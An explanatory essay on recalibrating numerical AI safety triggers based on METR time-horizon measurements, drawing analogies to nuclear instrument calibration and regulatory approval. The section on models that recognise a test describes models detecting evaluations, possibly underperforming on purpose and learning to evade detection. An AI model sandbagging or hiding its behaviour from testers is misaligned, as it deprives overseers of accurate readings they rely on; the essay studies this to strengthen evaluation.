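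Some disagreements between scoring rules are too large to cover with margin. For example, the two ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 2.65 doublings. Adding that difference to the first row would lower the trigger from 10 hours to 1.6 hours, which the leading models passed long ago, so developers have to settle the scoring rule in advance.

Restating a trigger also uses up margin. With five anchors, the 95/95 tolerance factor is 5.08, so the next model's shift could plausibly differ from the average by 1.09 doublings. To make the three-hour trigger act no later than before for nearly any model, a developer would have to lower it to 104 minutes instead of raising it to 221. The lowered trigger would trip on o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, eight months before Claude Opus 4.5, the first model in the comparison table to exceed three hours under version 1.0. With twenty anchors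 and the same scatter, the developer would only have to lower the trigger to 147 minutes.

Testers should rerun the anchors whenever the method changes, and periodically even when it doesn't, to catch unplanned drift. A nuclear plant's 18-month interval would be far too long, because horizons that double every four months grow 23-fold in that time. After four months, the best model's horizon is already twice that of the strongest anchor, and nobody has checked the correction above that anchor's horizon. Rerunning the anchors about every four months, and adding the newest model to them each time, would keep the gap to roughly one doubling.

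A trigger based on acceleration needs time to gather data too. In simulations, the method of Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. Applied to real data, it showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just under their threshold of 2. A small change in method could have moved that result over the threshold, so such a signal should lead to an investigation before a pause. Ho and colleagues also recommend combining it with other evidence.

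### No reference standard

A technician calibrates a pressure transmitter against a test gauge that was itself checked against a more accurate one. No AI model has a known true time horizon, so the anchors can show that two methods disagree but not which is right.

For many triggers that is enough. A metal block of unknown length can still show whether a ruler has changed, as long as the block stays the same. The anchors serve the same purpose if they are fixed. A company may change the software behind a model it offers online, so at least some anchors should be models whose weights testers can download and run themselves.

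Human working times provide a loose connection to an outside standard. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For lengths that researchers estimated without timing anyone, the range is a factor of four. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1.

A second, independent metric can also help. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found horizons doubling about every five months on a different benchmark, using a language model's estimates of human completion times. METR's original figure was about seven months. The similar rates give some support to the trend, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular model is above or below a three-hour trigger. Two metrics can also share an error, as redundant transmitters do when they drift together.

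### Few models, and none alike

A plant may have forty transmitters of the same make and model, but AI models differ in design and training, and only a few are near the trigger at any time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the lack of historical data as one reason risk thresholds are harder to set for AI than in other industries.

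Among the five newer anchors, the three Claude models rose by 12 percent on average and the two OpenAI models by 41 percent. Using only the Claude anchors would give a restated trigger of 201 minutes, and using only the OpenAI anchors would give 254. The difference between the two groups falls just short of significance at the 5 percent level, so it may be due to chance. But Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

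More detailed records help a little. Each anchor attempts more than 200 tasks, and comparing its results task by task gives a fairly precise estimate of how they changed. That estimate doesn't show how the next model's results will change, just as extra calibration points on one transmitter are little help in predicting another's drift. It is better to use anchors from several developers and keep a wide margin until there are more anchors.

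A trigger defined relative to one named model would have the same problem. Suppose a developer had promised to act when a model reached twice GPT-5's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times GPT-5's horizon under version 1.0 and 1.5 times under version 1.1, so the trigger would have tripped under the old method but not the new one. The average horizon of several reference models would be a steadier baseline.

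### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pressure transmitter, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and reported that the model had substantial situational awareness. Older anchor models may do this less, so the shift measured on them might not apply to a newer model. If a model deliberately did badly, its readings could be too low under both methods and still agree.

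Testers can look for this by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model extensively, shared incidents with METR and did not train the model to hide its reasoning. METR also warned that later models with fewer visible problems might have learned to evade detection, and that a test before release cannot rule this out. A developer should therefore treat a reading below the trigger as weaker evidence than a reading above it.

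Some models may instead score too high because they have seen the tasks before. Testers can check for this by scoring private tasks separately. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40 percent, although the horizons of most models change little. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Four of the five public tasks on which the model beat its predecessor involved optimisation in AI research, which the model is generally good at.

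### Replacing a saturated benchmark

A transmitter can stay in service for decades, but an AI benchmark may stop being useful much sooner. Within weeks of releasing its enlarged task suite, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in a progress report for February 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that benchmarks degrade faster than people can replace them, and calls for a lasting, independent body to keep renewing the tests.

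Testers can replace a benchmark and still continue the metric's history if they run the old and new benchmarks side by side early enough. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, scores change fastest with capability around 50 percent and very little near 100 percent. A capability estimate based on a score of 98 percent has about 3.6 times the error of one based on a score of 50 percent, and matching the latter's precision would take about thirteen times as many questions. If testers wait until models score near 100 percent on the old benchmark, they will have only imprecise estimates for linking it to the new one.

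The new benchmark has the opposite problem, because at first most models score close to zero on it. Ho and colleagues think this makes their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks too high. The best time to link the two benchmarks is therefore when the same few models have mid-range scores on both. If no model does, the tester can link them through a third benchmark of intermediate difficulty, but this adds a second conversion error.

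### Who may change a trigger

Hope Creek needed the NRC's approval to change the intervals in its licence, and the approval took about fourteen months. AI developers mostly write and revise their own safety frameworks.

The cyber section of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a recent case. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed the ability to greatly enhance or automate destructive cyber attacks as a possible concern, but said the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but the policy no longer commits it to safeguards based on the results.

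The earlier version had never included a setpoint, so Anthropic did not move one. The closest equivalent at a plant would be to keep reading a gauge after cancelling plans to connect it to a trip. But before a plant could drop a commitment in its technical specifications, it would have to justify the change to the NRC.

The NRC's approval process would be too slow for AI metrics. Time horizons that double every four months grow elevenfold in fourteen months. METR changed its method twice within five weeks in early 2026, and it should not have to leave a known mistake in place while a regulator considers the correction.

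Under a faster arrangement in the nuclear industry, the NRC approves a method once and plants then use it themselves. Hope Creek's programme for setting its own test intervals works this way. For an AI metric, a regulator could approve the list of anchors, the formula for restating the trigger and the largest shift allowed without a new review. Testers could then correct a mistake or add tasks on the same day, publish both sets of readings and apply the formula. A larger shift, a new scoring rule or the removal of a trigger would need approval first.

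The Institute for Law & AI similarly recommends reviewing legal definitions at predictable intervals and updating them through set procedures. It notes that companies worry about sudden changes, that some people fear giving agencies too much discretion, and that state agencies may lack the knowledge to do the work. A fixed formula would help with the first two concerns. The third is harder, since someone outside the company would still need to be able to run the anchors and check the arithmetic.

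The formula applies only to numerical triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies have capability thresholds, but says that most policies, unlike those of xAI and Magic, do not rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Before anyone could restate such a threshold for a new test, the developer would have to say which reading on the old test counted as crossing it.
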